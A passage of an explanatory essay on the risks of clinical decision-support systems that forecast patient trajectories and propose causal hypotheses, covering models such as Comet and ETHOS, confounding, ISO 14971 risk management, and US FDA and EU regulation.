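# Risk assessment of a clinical decision-support system that predicts patient trajectories and proposes causal hypotheses

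## What the system does and how it can cause harm

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals have used simple kinds for decades, such as alerts that two drugs interact, or early warning scores that add up points for pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. A newer kind takes in a patient's whole coded record and produces a trajectory prediction and a list of causal hypotheses. The trajectory prediction is a forecast of the sequence of diagnoses, test results, treatments and admissions the patient is likely to have. The causal hypotheses are untested statements that changing one thing, such as a drug, would change an outcome. Assessing the risks of such a system means working out how it could injure patients, how often and how badly, and what would prevent it.

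In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman is in hospital with heart failure and moderate kidney disease. She takes an anti-inflammatory painkiller for her knees and two diuretics (drugs that clear excess fluid through the kidneys). Her doctor plans to send her home tomorrow. The system estimates her risk of readmission within 30 days at 18%. It also shows the most common course in its simulations, which includes a clinic visit in the first two weeks, worsening kidney tests and a change of medication. Below that, it lists two causal hypotheses, that stopping the painkiller would protect her kidneys and that stopping the second diuretic would lower her chance of readmission.

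The two hypotheses look alike on the screen. Doctors have long known that this class of painkiller can damage weak kidneys. But they also tend to add a second diuretic for the sickest patients, who return to hospital more often whatever they take, so the hypothesis about the diuretic may rest only on a misleading link, which statisticians call confounding. If her doctor stops the diuretic because of it, her lungs may fill with fluid.

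### How a trajectory model makes a forecast

A trajectory model produces the forecast. It works much like a large language model, but with medical events in place of words. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for Comet, a model from Epic, the American company whose software holds the records of many hospitals.

The software first turns the record into a sequence of tokens in chronological order, each representing an event or part of one. Comet's vocabulary has 7,105 tokens. A diagnosis takes one to three of them, depending on how specific the code is. A blood test takes two, one for the test and one for the tenth of all recorded results that the value falls in. Other tokens mark the passage of time, in steps of a few minutes to several months. The conversion leaves out clinical notes, images, blood pressures and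 allergies, and it keeps the names of drugs but not their doses. A slightly high potassium level and one that could stop the heart can both fall in the top tenth and so get the same token.

Then comes training. The model receives the beginning of a patient's sequence and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that did follow would have had a higher probability. In symbols, it minimises the sum of

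−log p(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

over every position j in every record, where yⱼ is the token at that position.

This procedure does not separate the course of a disease from the behaviour of the people treating it, since both leave events in the record. *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) traces the output of its model, ETHOS, through the record of one patient who died in hospital. When a lactate test entered the record, the patient's estimated combined risk of death, intensive care or a long stay rose from 41% to 56%, before the model had received the result. The estimate returned to its previous level once the result was added. Doctors order lactate tests when they are worried about a patient, so the order itself is informative.

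To make a forecast, the software gives the trained model the patient's record up to today and draws the next event at random according to the model's probabilities. It adds that event to the sequence and draws another, continuing until the simulated time passes the date of interest. This produces one possible future, and the software repeats the process dozens or hundreds of times. Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* that errors may accumulate over a long forecast, because each draw builds on the draws before it.

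The risk of an event is the share of futures that contain it. Suppose the system simulates 200 futures for the woman with heart failure, and 36 of them contain a readmission within 30 days. Then

risk = 36 / 200 = 0.18, or 18%.

Another 200 futures would give a slightly different count. The standard error from this sampling is

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 percentage points, so repeated runs would mostly give figures between 13% and 23%.

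That error depends only on the number of simulations and does not measure whether the model is right. If 30% of patients like her actually return, 10,000 futures from the same model would still give about 18%, now with a sampling error of 0.4 points. In Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah call these models simulators and warn that frequencies among simulated futures may not match frequencies among real patients. One check they ask for is calibration, which means that about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk should go on to have the event. A clinician could easily mistake the sampling error for the whole uncertainty. The 95% bands that Renc and colleagues draw around their risk curves, for example, cover only sampling error.

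Counting simulated futures can also distort the risk estimate. For first diagnoses of six diseases, Waxler and colleagues simulated 60 futures per patient, so the smallest risk above zero was 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Each disease developed in fewer than 1.5% of patients. A patient whose true risk is 1% therefore gets either zero or a figure that is too high. Some futures also reach their length limit before the date of interest. Comet's formula drops these unless the event has already occurred in them. If 10 of the woman's 200 futures stopped early without a readmission, her risk would become 36 / 190, or 19%. Stanford HAI's list of checks includes reporting how often this happens.

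### Comet, now Curiosity

Epic built Comet from Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from 310 health systems. Waxler and colleagues used records from 118 million patients, covering 115 billion medical events, and held back a tenth of the patients for testing. They tested Comet on 78 tasks, including diagnosis, the course of existing disease, length of stay and readmission, and compared it with models they had trained for each task alone. These were usually gradient-boosted decision trees, a simpler method that uses counts of medical codes and ignores their order. Comet matched or outperformed the single-task models on most tasks without being trained for any of them specifically.

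The results below are AUROC scores for the largest Comet model. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Event | Comet | Best single-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days of discharge | 0.770 | 0.718 |
| Worsening of existing heart failure within 2 years | 0.827 | 0.788 |
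| Heart attack within 1 year, patients treated for high blood fats | 0.809 | 0.855 |
| Stroke within 1 year, patients treated for high blood fats | 0.815 | 0.855 |
| First heart attack within 2 years, general population | 0.801 | 0.852 |

Comet lost on all eight outcomes for patients treated for high blood fats, and Waxler and colleagues write that they do not know why. On first diagnoses in the general population, it lost five of six comparisons by AUROC but won all six by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the flagged patients get the disease and is better suited to rare events. A hospital with a good stroke model for its cholesterol clinic would probably rank those patients' stroke risk less accurately if it switched to Comet, even though Comet is the better general tool.

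A model can also rank patients well while giving risk figures that are all too high or all too low. The calibration results are encouraging. For the number of hospital, emergency and office visits in the coming year, the largest model's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.4 to 5 percentage points on average. But the test patients came from the same health systems and years as the training patients, and a new hospital would be a harder test. *Clin-JEPA*, a paper on another kind of record model, cites work by Burkhart and colleagues, who trained a next-event model on one hospital's records and found that it did worse at another.

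Epic has since renamed the model family Curiosity. *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* covers 3,000 adults whom emergency departments sent home in 2022 after treatment for abdominal pain. Curiosity was much better than decision trees at identifying patients who would return within 30 days and be admitted, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.70. The researchers also sorted what happened next into 36 possible courses. The course Curiosity rated most likely was correct for 45.9% of patients, compared with 41.0% for the trees. A screen showing only each patient's most likely course would therefore have been wrong for more than half of them, even though the model was good at estimating risk.

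Curiosity is not yet part of routine care. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026) announced that researchers would have access from February 2026, with tools for viewing projected trajectories. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reported that by August 2026 twenty healthcare organisations were working to validate the model, and that Epic planned to release it inside its record software in March 2027. Epic promises a case-by-case evaluation before the model enters daily use in any workflow. The published tests all used past patient records, and Waxler and colleagues leave prospective studies, which would follow new patients over time, to future work.

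Delphi-2M is much smaller and forecasts further ahead, covering more than 1,000 diseases over as long as 20 years. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort, and tested it unchanged on data from 1.9 million Danes. In the first simulated year, 17% of its diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for a forecast based on age and sex alone. It predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single blood test. ETHOS, the model in the lactate example, uses records from one Boston hospital, and a companion tool called ARES converts its simulated futures into risk levels from 1 to 5. Renc and colleagues had done no formal usability testing with frontline clinicians. A study protocol, *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction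 Models for Clinical Triage*, describes a plan to show the scores to clinicians as they decide which patients to see first.

### Where the causal hypotheses come from

Comet produces only the forecast. Waxler and colleagues list what-if questions, such as what would follow if a patient started metformin today, among the things still to build. A system that also offers causal hypotheses needs another component, and developers have several ways to make one:

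- Graph search. A program looks for variables in the records that stay associated after it accounts for the others, and draws a network of arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects. An arrow from the painkiller to kidney function becomes a hypothesis about the painkiller.
- Comparison of treated and untreated patients. A program finds past patients who resembled this one, separates those who took the drug from those who did not, and compares how they fared.
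- Simulation with a changed treatment. A program adds or removes a drug in the patient's sequence, generates the futures again and compares the two risks. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tried a version of this with a blood-pressure drug in artificial data, where they knew the true effect, and came close to it.
- Text from a language model. The model receives the record, or a summary of it, and writes hypotheses that draw on the medical literature in its training data.

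Any of these could produce a sentence such as "stopping the second diuretic would lower her chance of readmission", and a clinician could not tell from the wording which one had. Comparisons between treatments are also already available in the clinic, although Curiosity is not. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic's Best Care Choices for My Patient, which shows clinicians how similar patients responded to different treatments, was live at nearly 60 organisations in August 2026.

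### Three paths to harm

The system cannot injure anyone by itself. Harm comes from what a person, or another piece of software, does with an output.

A clinician may believe a wrong output. Suppose the woman had most of her earlier admissions at a hospital outside the network. The model has only a partial record and predicts a readmission risk of 5% when the true figure is 30%. Her doctor cancels the nurse visit planned for her third day at home, and nobody notices that she is gaining fluid. Waxler and colleagues list care outside the contributing health systems as a limitation of their data. An error in the other direction can expose a low-risk patient to tests and drugs she does not need. The bad hypothesis about the second diuretic also causes harm when a clinician believes it. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions, leads to errors of commission,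 in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

A correct forecast can also lead to the wrong treatment. The 18% is a prediction under current care, which assumes that patients will be treated as they were in the model's training data. Her doctor reads 18% as low and drops the clinic visit. But most of the past patients behind that figure had a clinic visit, which may partly explain why so few came back. The doctor needed a prediction under intervention, which estimates the outcome if a specified treatment is given or withheld. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that simulate patients over time, argues that forecasting and comparing treatments are distinct capabilities and that neither should be treated as the other.

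The patient in the lactate example shows how harmful such a misreading could be. The patient's estimated risk of intensive care jumped to nearly 100% when the code for inserting a breathing tube into the windpipe entered the record. Renc and colleagues caution that such a jump reflects how ill the patient already was and comes too late to guide treatment. Anyone who took it as a reason not to insert the tube would be mistaking a response to the illness for a cause of the risk.

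The remaining path is autonomous treatment selection, in which software chooses a patient's treatment from the system's output and no clinician decides that case. A hospital might write a rule that any heart-failure patient with a readmission risk above 15% gets an extra dose of diuretic under a standing order. The woman scores 18%, so a nurse gives her the dose without her doctor considering whether she should have it, and her already weak kidneys get worse. Whether she gets the dose would also depend partly on chance. If the model's long-run figure for her is 18%, about one in six runs of 200 simulated futures would put her at 15% or below, and on those runs she would not get the extra dose.

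One product will soon include the parts needed for such a link. Fierce Healthcare describes Agent Factory, Epic's platform for AI agents that act across hospital workflows, and quotes an Epic executive who describes it and Curiosity as parts of a single integrated system. The hospital-built agent in the article does clerical work, summarising requests to transfer patients.

### The vocabulary of medical-device risk management

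Engineers who assess medical devices share a vocabulary from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of such devices. Its terms are useful for a clinical decision-support system whether or not the law counts the system as a medical device. That classification varies by country and depends partly on the system's intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the system is for, who may use it and for which patients.

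| Term | Meaning | In the case of the thin record |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | The screen shows 5% when the true risk is 30% |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose someone to the hazard | Her doctor relies on the 5% and cancels the nurse visit |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health | Fluid fills her lungs at home |
| Severity | How bad the harm could be | Emergency admission, possibly death |
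| Probability | How likely the harm is | The chance of the whole chain, from wrong figure to injury |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after preventive measures | Thin records that the software fails to detect |

The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Assessors often split the probability into P₁, the chance that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂, the chance that it then leads to harm. As an invented example, suppose that in 1 discharge in 500 the system shows a falsely low risk and the clinician cancels follow-up because of it, and that 1 in 10 of those patients comes to serious harm. The probability of serious harm is then 1/500 × 1/10, or 1 in 5,000. A hospital group with 20,000 such discharges a year would expect four patients to be seriously harmed. P₁ is hard to estimate because it depends on how clinicians behave as much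 as on how accurate the model is.

The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk, and the maker has to consider them in order. The first is inherently safe design, which for the diuretic rule would mean building the system with no connection to the software that places orders. The second is protective measures in the device, such as a lock that holds every order until a named clinician has opened the case and confirmed it. The last is information for safety, which includes warnings (such as a label reading "not for treatment decisions"), instructions and, where appropriate, training. Safe design and protective measures are technical blocks, which are software features that make a misuse impossible or harder. Warnings and training are procedural blocks, as are a hospital's own rules about who may act on an output.

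Declaring a use unintended does not exempt a maker from this work, because ISO 14971 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, including departures from the intended use that result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a busy doctor can predictably read a low forecast as permission to skip a clinic visit. The ranking of the doctor's review depends on how the maker builds the system. Her review is part of a protective measure if the software will not release an order until she confirms it, but it is information for safety, the lowest-ranked option, if the manual only instructs her to check each output.

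## The view that a clinician's review is the main safeguard

On each of the three paths to harm, a clinician either accepted an output or never considered it. One safeguard is to have a clinician review every output and decide what to do. US law relies on this safeguard more openly than any other body of rules, and exempts some software from regulation because of it.

### The case for relying on the clinician

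Clinicians know things that the record omits. The doctor treating the 71-year-old woman with heart failure can see that she is breathless after walking to the bathroom, and can learn that she takes the painkiller only on bad days or that a daughter is coming to stay for a month. A record like Comet's, without clinical notes, would show none of this. If the model predicts a 5% risk because its data lack her admissions to another hospital, she can tell her doctor about them.

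The clinician also answers for the decision. A doctor who harms a patient by following bad advice may face a negligence claim or lose her licence, so she has a reason to check the advice first. US law builds on this responsibility. Its exemption covers only software for health professionals, whom the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) defines as people with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care. The same advice shown to a patient or a relative makes the software a medical device. (The FDA, the Food and Drug Administration, regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States.)

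Finally, the clinician can reject the output. Suppose the system shows a falsely low risk in a share *w* of discharges, and clinicians catch a share *c* of these errors. The probability that a patient loses her follow-up because of the error is then

P₁ = w × (1 − c).

If w is 1 in 100 and c is 80%, P₁ is 1 in 500, as in the earlier example of a hospital group that expected four serious injuries a year. If clinicians caught only half of the errors, the group would expect ten injuries a year from the same software. Review can also catch errors that nobody foresaw, whereas a technical block stops only the misuses its designers thought of.

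The weakness of this view is that it depends entirely on c, which experiments on automation bias have tried to measure. The value of c will also vary with the error. A doctor is more likely to question a 5% risk estimate for a patient who is visibly struggling to breathe than a plausible but wrong sentence about a diuretic.

### Four criteria in US law

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. A maker can sell such software without asking the FDA to clear it. To qualify, a software function must meet all four of these criteria:

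1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
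4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

Under the fourth criterion, the regulator does not have to examine the grounds for a recommendation if a clinician can. But the criterion concerns what the maker intends. It requires software that makes review possible, not evidence that clinicians in a given hospital carry it out.

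Congress still lets the health secretary bring a function back under device law, after giving notice and taking comments, if the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA publishes non-binding guidance on how it interprets the criteria, so makers know what to expect. The 2022 version was strict, and critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions that the statute did not contain, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued a looser version on 6 January 2026 without first seeking public comment.

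The largest change concerns single recommendations. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, and it counted a risk score for a particular disease as such an answer. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 2022 guidance with the new version criterion by criterion. Software that gives a single answer still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA also removed the sentence about risk scores and included several risk scores among its examples of software it does not plan to regulate. It could withdraw this policy, known as enforcement discretion, without any change in the law. Covington notes that the guidance does not explain how a maker should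 show that only one option is appropriate.

The change on time-critical use matters less in practice, because software for urgent decisions is a device under either version. The 2022 guidance excluded it under Criterion 3, although that criterion doesn't mention time. The new version excludes it under Criterion 4, on the ground that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. The text of 6 January still had a line about this under Criterion 3, as the National Law Review noticed. The FDA removed the line when it replaced the document on 29 January, and the revision note in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the new text, describes the deletion as a minor correction. Neither version defines "time-critical". The FDA's reason for the exclusion is that automation bias grows when people have to act quickly. Cooley's *Automation Bias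 and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's briefing, objects that the FDA supports this concern with only one paper, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute.

To let a clinician "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, the FDA recommends that the maker provide:

- the intended use, the intended users and the patients the software is for;
- the inputs, with their relevance, how to obtain them and what quality they need;
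- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of the clinical studies that validated it;
- for each patient, the relevant facts and any gaps, such as missing or unexpected input values.

There is no exception for complex or proprietary software, but the 2026 version allows a summary of the method and warns against giving clinicians too much detail.

Two of the FDA's examples show how software can fail this test even when the decision is not urgent. One suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, and does not identify the key variables behind each recommendation. The other ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies.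 Its inputs are clear, but it fails because the clinician cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

### Applying the guidance to the system's outputs

The FDA mainly uses pairs of examples to distinguish the functions it intends to regulate from those it doesn't. In each row below, it intends to leave the first function unregulated and to regulate the second. The last column comes from the slides of a March FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

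| Left alone | Regulated as a device | Criteria failed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, from patient characteristics and published evidence | Risk of death during surgery or in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | 4 |
| The same transplant forecast | A version that adds images, genomic data or other sources not well understood and accepted for that use | 1 and 2 |
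| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test | The same risk for the next 24 hours | 4 |
| The same cardiovascular forecast | A version that adds gene variants with no established relevance | 1 and 2 |

The law applies to each function separately, and one product can contain both exempt and regulated functions. The outputs on the doctor's screen therefore need to be classified separately as exempt or regulated.

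It is unclear whether the FDA would class the 18% risk of readmission within 30 days as time-critical. The prediction resembles the transplant forecast in that it covers weeks and nobody has to act on it within minutes. But the FDA regulates software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from information such as daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure, and classes that function as time-critical. The daily readings suggest that this software warns about the next few days, unlike a 30-day forecast made at discharge, but the FDA's example gives no time limit.

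The inputs are a bigger problem. The cardiovascular score uses a few familiar measurements, and adding one type of data without established relevance is enough to make it a device. Comet can use thousands of tokens, and nobody has established the relevance of each to readmission. Some may carry an odd kind of information, like the lactate order in the ETHOS example. Using a sequence of results may also be a problem under Criterion 1. The FDA regards a single test result as medical information but treats a series of troponin readings over 24 hours, used to estimate the size of a heart attack, as a pattern. A model that processes every result from a hospital stay in order will sometimes include such a series. A cautious maker would treat the 18% estimate as a device function unless the FDA told it otherwise.

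The case for exempting software that shows only the most common course in the simulations is weaker. The FDA will accept software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. For patients with abdominal pain, Curiosity's most likely course was wrong more often than it was right, so the alternatives were not improbable. Showing several courses with their frequencies would be closer to the ranked lists that satisfy Criterion 3, but those lists contain options for a clinician to choose from, such as tests or drugs, rather than predictions of a patient's future course.

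The painkiller hypothesis is the easiest output to exempt. The guidance exempts warnings that a drug is unsuitable for a patient with a particular disease, such as a warning against giving certain beta blockers to someone with asthma. If the screen cites the painkiller's approved label and shows the woman's kidney tests, her doctor can check the advice in a minute.

The hypothesis about the second diuretic, however, is exploratory and untested, so it does not fit the FDA's description of information from "well-understood and accepted sources." The FDA says that information from such sources, which include peer-reviewed literature and clinical guidelines, generally reflects knowledge that the medical or scientific community widely accepts and that evidence supports. The maker could argue that the phrase concerns the inputs, and that the diagnoses, prescriptions and test results are all ordinary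 medical information. But the FDA also regulates software that generates a specific diagnostic recommendation from information that nobody can trace to accepted sources, and an association found by searching records looks very similar to such information. The maker could also cite a peer-reviewed paper about its method, but that would support the method in general without showing that stopping this drug helps patients like her.

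Some doubt remains because, as Covington observes, the guidance does not address tools built on emerging evidence or new kinds of data. Still, Cooley lists software that predicts a patient's response to an intervention among the functions the FDA regards as devices, and the diuretic hypothesis makes such a prediction. The better reading is that a causal hypothesis cannot count as accepted information while it is exploratory. If good studies later support it, the software can cite them.

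The standing order for an extra dose of diuretic most clearly fails Criterion 3, which excludes software intended to replace or direct a professional's judgment. The nurse who gives the dose is a health professional under the FDA's definition, but the order still fails if the rule already determines whether she gives it.

None of this prevents a maker from selling these functions, but a clinician's review would not be enough to exempt most of them from FDA oversight.

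### The EU adds human oversight to device regulation

European law gives the clinician's review a smaller role. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software in class IIa or above requires the involvement of an independent assessor, called a notified body. Even if the woman's doctor can fully check the diuretic hypothesis, the software is still regulated as a medical device. Because fluid in the lungs can kill, the hypothesis could well put the software in class IIb or III.

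According to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, the EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs third-party assessment. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

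US guidance treats automation bias mainly as a reason to deny the exemption when a decision is urgent. The EU rule also covers non-urgent decisions, but it requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not be enough to resist it.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which may matter to public hospitals. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applies to hospitals using AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood the AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

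The duties may be reduced again before they take effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act's annex. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then not apply to devices unless a further act applied them. The July regulation made that move for machinery but left medical devices where they were. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, from the industry's trade association, describes the pending revision of device law as critical to addressing its remaining concerns. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is due to vote on that revision in December 2026. Other groups want more outside checking. The TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*,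 a statement from the association of German testing bodies, warns that the member states' position on the reform would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. The association's members carry out such checks, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Can anyone review the basis of such a forecast?

The main objection to this view is that nobody can review the basis of a forecast from a model with a billion parameters. A doctor who doubts a recommendation drawn from a guideline can read the guideline's reasoning. The 18% forecast, however, comes from many simulated events, and the model calculated the probabilities for each one from all of its parameters together. No step in that calculation corresponds to a clinical reason that she could accept or dispute. If reviewing the basis of a forecast means retracing how the software reached it, she cannot do it, and her approval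 adds little protection.

Defenders of review reply that the clinician needs to know what went into the forecast, how well the model has performed on patients like hers, and where it is likely to fail, but does not need to retrace the calculation. The FDA's guidance largely supports this reply. It includes "AI/ML techniques" among the methods that a label can summarise and does not suggest that the clinician must follow the computation. One of its examples of exempt software, a tool for patients with chronic lung disease, compares the patient's daily step count with those of similar people in a database and points out days with missing data. A trajectory model could likewise come with a display of similar real patients and their outcomes.

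But the guidance calls for more than a general description. The mammogram software failed partly because the clinician could not see which variables had influenced the recommendation. According to the guidance, clinicians also benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the individual patient. A trajectory model does not explain this by itself, and a list of the inputs does not show which of them mattered.

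How well the reply works depends on the output. It works well for the patient whose record was incomplete, because a doctor who has just heard about three earlier admissions knows to ignore the 5% estimate if the screen shows that the model found none. It works fairly well for the 18% estimate, provided the screen shows that the estimate assumes the usual follow-up and the doctor reads this before cancelling the clinic visit.

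Clinician review works badly for the diuretic. All the inputs may be correct and the forecasting model may have excellent validation results, but those results don't show whether stopping a drug would help. The doctor has to realise that confounding could explain the association. A heart specialist probably would, but a junior doctor covering three wards at night might not, and the inputs and validation results would not tell her.

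Defenders can also point out that doctors rely on many things they cannot inspect, such as the laboratory analyser that produces a potassium result. The comparison is fair, but the analyser is a regulated device, and people with the time and expertise to test it did so before the doctor saw the result. When software qualifies for the US exemption, no regulator has to check the validation summary before the doctor reads it. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA has often been too cautious about low-risk software, still warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. A doctor with a few minutes per patient can notice that someone is more breathless than yesterday, but she is badly placed to judge whether a model's test data were independent of its training data. Someone else should examine the validation before she uses the model.

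## The view that a forecast should not guide treatment unless it was built to

Even if an expert found nothing wrong with the forecasting model's validation, the doctor would still not know whether she could safely cancel the clinic visit. Validation compares forecasts with what happened to patients who received the usual care, and cancelling the visit departs from that care. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They argue that many prediction models cannot properly inform a choice of treatment, however accurate they are. A developer who wants to support that choice has to build the model for it, with methods designed to separate causes from associations.

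### Predictions under current care and under intervention

Let X stand for everything the record holds about a patient today, Y for the outcome (1 if she is readmitted, 0 if not) and T for a treatment (1 if she gets it, 0 if she does not). An ordinary forecast estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the share of patients with this record who have the outcome. Some of those patients had the treatment and some did not, so the forecast is an average over their doctors' choices:

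P(Y = 1 | X) = P(T = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, T = 1) + P(T = 0 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0).

This is the prediction under current care. Some invented numbers show what it hides. Say that 90% of past patients like the woman with heart failure had a clinic visit within two weeks, and that 16% of them were readmitted. Of the 10% who had no visit, 36% were readmitted. Then

0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.18.

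Cancelling the visit would put the woman in the group of patients who don't have one, whose risk is twice the 18% shown on the screen. The 18% isn't the risk for patients who have the visit either.

A prediction under intervention has a different form:

P(Y = 1 | do(T = t), X).

The "do" means setting the treatment to t for every patient with this record, whatever their doctors would otherwise have chosen. P(Y = 1 | X, T = t) covers only the patients whose doctors did choose t. In the example, 36% is the patient's risk without a visit only if the patients who had no visit were otherwise like the rest. If some of them missed it because they were too ill to travel, the missing visit explains only part of their higher risk.

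Van Geloven and colleagues want the doctor and patient to see two such figures, the risk with the treatment and the risk without it. The difference is the treatment effect, but each figure is also useful alone. A patient whose risk is very low without treatment may not need it even if it works well, and one whose outlook is poor even with treatment may prefer to avoid its burden.

Research on trajectory models has mostly been about forecasting under observed care. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier reviews of the field concentrated on this kind of prediction.

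### Three faulty ways of handling past treatment

Most data from ordinary care include patients who have already had the treatment the model is supposed to inform. Van Geloven and colleagues describe three common ways to handle this and use published models to show how each can mislead.

One approach is to include the treatment as a predictor. PREDICT, a model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease using inputs that include whether the person takes blood-pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes them, it estimates a risk of 15%. With that input changed to "no", the estimate falls to 11%. (*The risks of risk assessment*, a 2024 preprint by van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, uses a lower cholesterol ratio in its example and reports 11% with the drugs and 8% without.) This does not mean that she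 would be safer without the drugs. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk and is not among the model's inputs. The drug input therefore acts as a proxy for that history, a problem epidemiologists call confounding by indication.

A treatment or habit can be a misleading predictor for reasons other than confounding. Some models of patients with heart conditions predicted lower death rates for obese patients. Obesity is a cause of heart disease, so the thinner patients were more likely to have developed it from another cause, perhaps a worse one, which gaining weight would not remove. In a British study of more than 17 million adults, smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19, partly because the model also included lung disease, one of the ways smoking kills. The researchers had warned against interpreting their results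 causally, but policymakers did, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

Developers may instead restrict the data to patients who had the treatment, or to those who did not. A systematic review covered 58 studies of models that predict outcomes on ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet in 11 the stated main aim was to inform the decision to start it. Doctors had already judged those patients suitable, so the models contain no information about people judged unsuitable, and they give no risk without ECMO for anyone. Restricting the data to untreated people is no better. A version of PREDICT fitted only to people not taking blood-pressure drugs would again give the 75-year-old about 11%, because its data would come from a healthier group.

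The third approach is to ignore treatment, which yields a prediction under current care. In the 1990s researchers developed models to find pneumonia patients with a low risk of death, whom doctors could treat at home. The models classed patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had treated such patients intensively and successfully. Sending them home because of the forecast would have removed the care that made their predicted risk low. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to offer statins, has a milder form of the same fault. Its developers ignored that some people started statins during the ten years of follow-up. A person may therefore have a low score because similar people later took statins, and his doctor may then decide that he does not need them.

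A trajectory model can have all of these faults at once. Like PREDICT, it treats a drug already in the record as a predictor. It simulates later treatment as doctors used to give it and averages over the results, which has the same effect as ignoring that treatment. A user can add the remaining fault by sorting the simulated futures. If the woman's doctor compared the futures that contain a clinic visit with those that don't, the visit would look protective even if it did nothing, because a patient readmitted on day 3 cannot attend a clinic on day 10.

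### What happens when software changes a drug in a simulated future

The model has learned only which events tend to follow which records. If the second diuretic is deleted from the woman's record and the simulation is run again, the model predicts what tended to happen to patients whose records did not include the drug. Those patients differed from her in other ways too, so comparing the two simulations is not equivalent to an experiment.

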